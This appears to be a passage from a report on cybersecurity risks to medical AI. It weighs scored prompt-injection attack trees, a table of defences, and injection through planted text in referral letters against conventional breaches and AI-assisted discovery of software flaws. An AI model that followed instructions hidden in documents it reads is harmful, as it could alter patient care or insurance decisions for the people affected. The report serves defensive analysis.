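Nagaraja and Bahsi scored 15 branches, and 13 of them got exactly 7.5, including prompt injection, hijacked sessions, errors in the orchestrator and tampering with the model. Only intercepting a user's web connection (5.9) and flooding the model with prompts (6.5) scored lower. The study therefore doesn't show whether attacks on the model are more or less dangerous than conventional ones. Nagaraja and Bahsi say the scores tied because they assumed a system without defences that attackers could reach over the internet,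 and gave every goal the same severity. They treat the scores mainly as a way to compare defences.

The table gives their results for prompt injection aimed at a patient's care.

| Defence | Ease of attack | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Secure users' devices | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Secure all five footholds, with stronger logins, narrower permissions and better-protected connections | 1.62 | 5.3 |
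| Clean up and mark the text that reaches the model | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Secure all five footholds and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Securing every foothold reduced the score most. Adding human approval did not reduce it further, because the harder stage of an attack determines how easy the whole attack is. The researchers still see approval as a useful last check. For attacks on the orchestrator, limiting which tasks it could run and verifying the data passed between steps worked as well as securing all the footholds.

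These scores are analysts' judgements. Nagaraja and Bahsi based most of them on published flaws in comparable software and reasoned by analogy where they found no close match. Nobody tested the scores by attacking the assistant. The experiments also cast doubt on some of the assumptions. For instance, Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that delimiters make injection harder, but delimiters didn't protect MDAgents from planted text.

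The larger problem is that the tree's footholds don't include referral letters. In the tree, an attacker who wants to inject a prompt must steal a login or a software key, infect a user's computer, intercept a connection, or already be an authorised user. A clinic can send a referral letter without any of these. If the letter were added as a sixth foothold, better logins would not make it harder to use. The scoring method would still count them somewhat in the hospital's favour, because it sets the complexity of the injection by what is true of most footholds. A hospital that relied on this score could conclude that stronger logins had dealt with malicious letters.

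### Is it mostly ordinary software risk?

A sceptic could accept every experiment and still argue that medical AI is mainly exposed to ordinary software risks. Criminals broke into Change Healthcare with a password and into Xsolis with a phishing attack. Most steps in the EchoLeak and AI scribe attacks exploited conventional flaws, and Nagaraja and Bahsi's prompt injections begin with access gained by conventional means. Criminals have little reason to study how a hospital's model responds to hidden text while some organisations have no second check at login.

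Attackers also have more to gain from older methods. Ransomware can shut down a whole hospital and bring in millions of dollars, whereas it is not obvious who would pay for a false sentence in one patient's summary.

This argument explains the breach figures well. It also implies that a hospital still letting staff log in remotely with only a password should fix that before buying a prompt injection detector.

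But it describes extortion gangs better than other attackers. A dishonest doctor who wants an insurer's classifier to approve an operation has no use for a stolen password. A clinic or drug company that wants its treatment recommended might just word a document carefully. These attackers don't have to choose between attacking the model and stealing a password, because they want to influence the model itself.

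There is some evidence that attackers target a model when it blocks what they are trying to do. For example, scammers altered images of fake login pages to get past a commercial detector. Whether something similar happens in health care probably depends on how often a model's answer decides a payment or triggers an action.

The argument about cost could also weaken with time. If hospitals adopt stronger logins, stealing a password will become less useful, while sending a letter will cost the same. Most of the links in an attack like the one on the AI scribe have conventional fixes, but the attack may still have been impossible without the model.

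The evidence clearly supports one of the three claims, that AI systems give attackers more ways in. Whether those ways in are easier to use depends on the attacker. Sending a malicious letter requires less access than breaking into a system, but the sender usually can't see whether it worked. There is no good evidence yet that attacks have harmed AI systems in health care more than conventional ones, and the recorded harm is overwhelmingly to conventional systems.

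### AI that finds flaws in conventional software

Hospitals that use no AI also face a growing risk from it, because attackers can use AI to find flaws in ordinary software. Reports of "AI-driven attacks" usually refer to this kind of use, not to attacks on AI systems. Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items* reports that IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations in many industries found 56% more AI-driven attacks than the previous year's study. IBM sells security products, and the figure does not measure how often medical models were attacked.

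*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported on October 1, 2026 that Google's new model, Argon, had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. The security company Wiz was using Argon in a programme that scans critical public infrastructure and fixes serious problems for free. Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) noted that the vendor was also unnamed, so hospitals can't tell from the announcement whether they are affected.

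AI has also found flaws in OpenEMR, an open-source record system. PulseAugur's *AI uncovers 38 critical vulnerabilities in widely-used healthcare software*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that the security company AISLE found 38 flaws and worked on them with OpenEMR's developers. Some allowed SQL injection and could have let an intruder copy patient data on a large scale. Parameterised queries protect against SQL injection only where programmers have used them, and AI is good at finding omissions.

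In both cases, the people looking for flaws wanted to fix them, but criminals are looking for flaws too. In May 2026, Google reported that hackers had used an LLM to discover an unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. The flaw let them get around two-factor authentication, the kind of second login check that was missing at Change Healthcare (Fortune, 2026). Google disrupted the operation before it did any damage. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) adds that a North Korean military group used AI to test thousands of exploits, and quotes a warning that many more AI-found flaws have probably gone untraced. That warning is an informed guess, since nobody has counted the untraced flaws.

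The same tools can help both attackers and defenders, and Google gave Argon to selected defenders before releasing it more widely. Health care may benefit less from this head start than other industries, because hospitals are slow to install patches. Attackers can study a published patch to find out what it fixes, then look for hospitals that haven't installed it.
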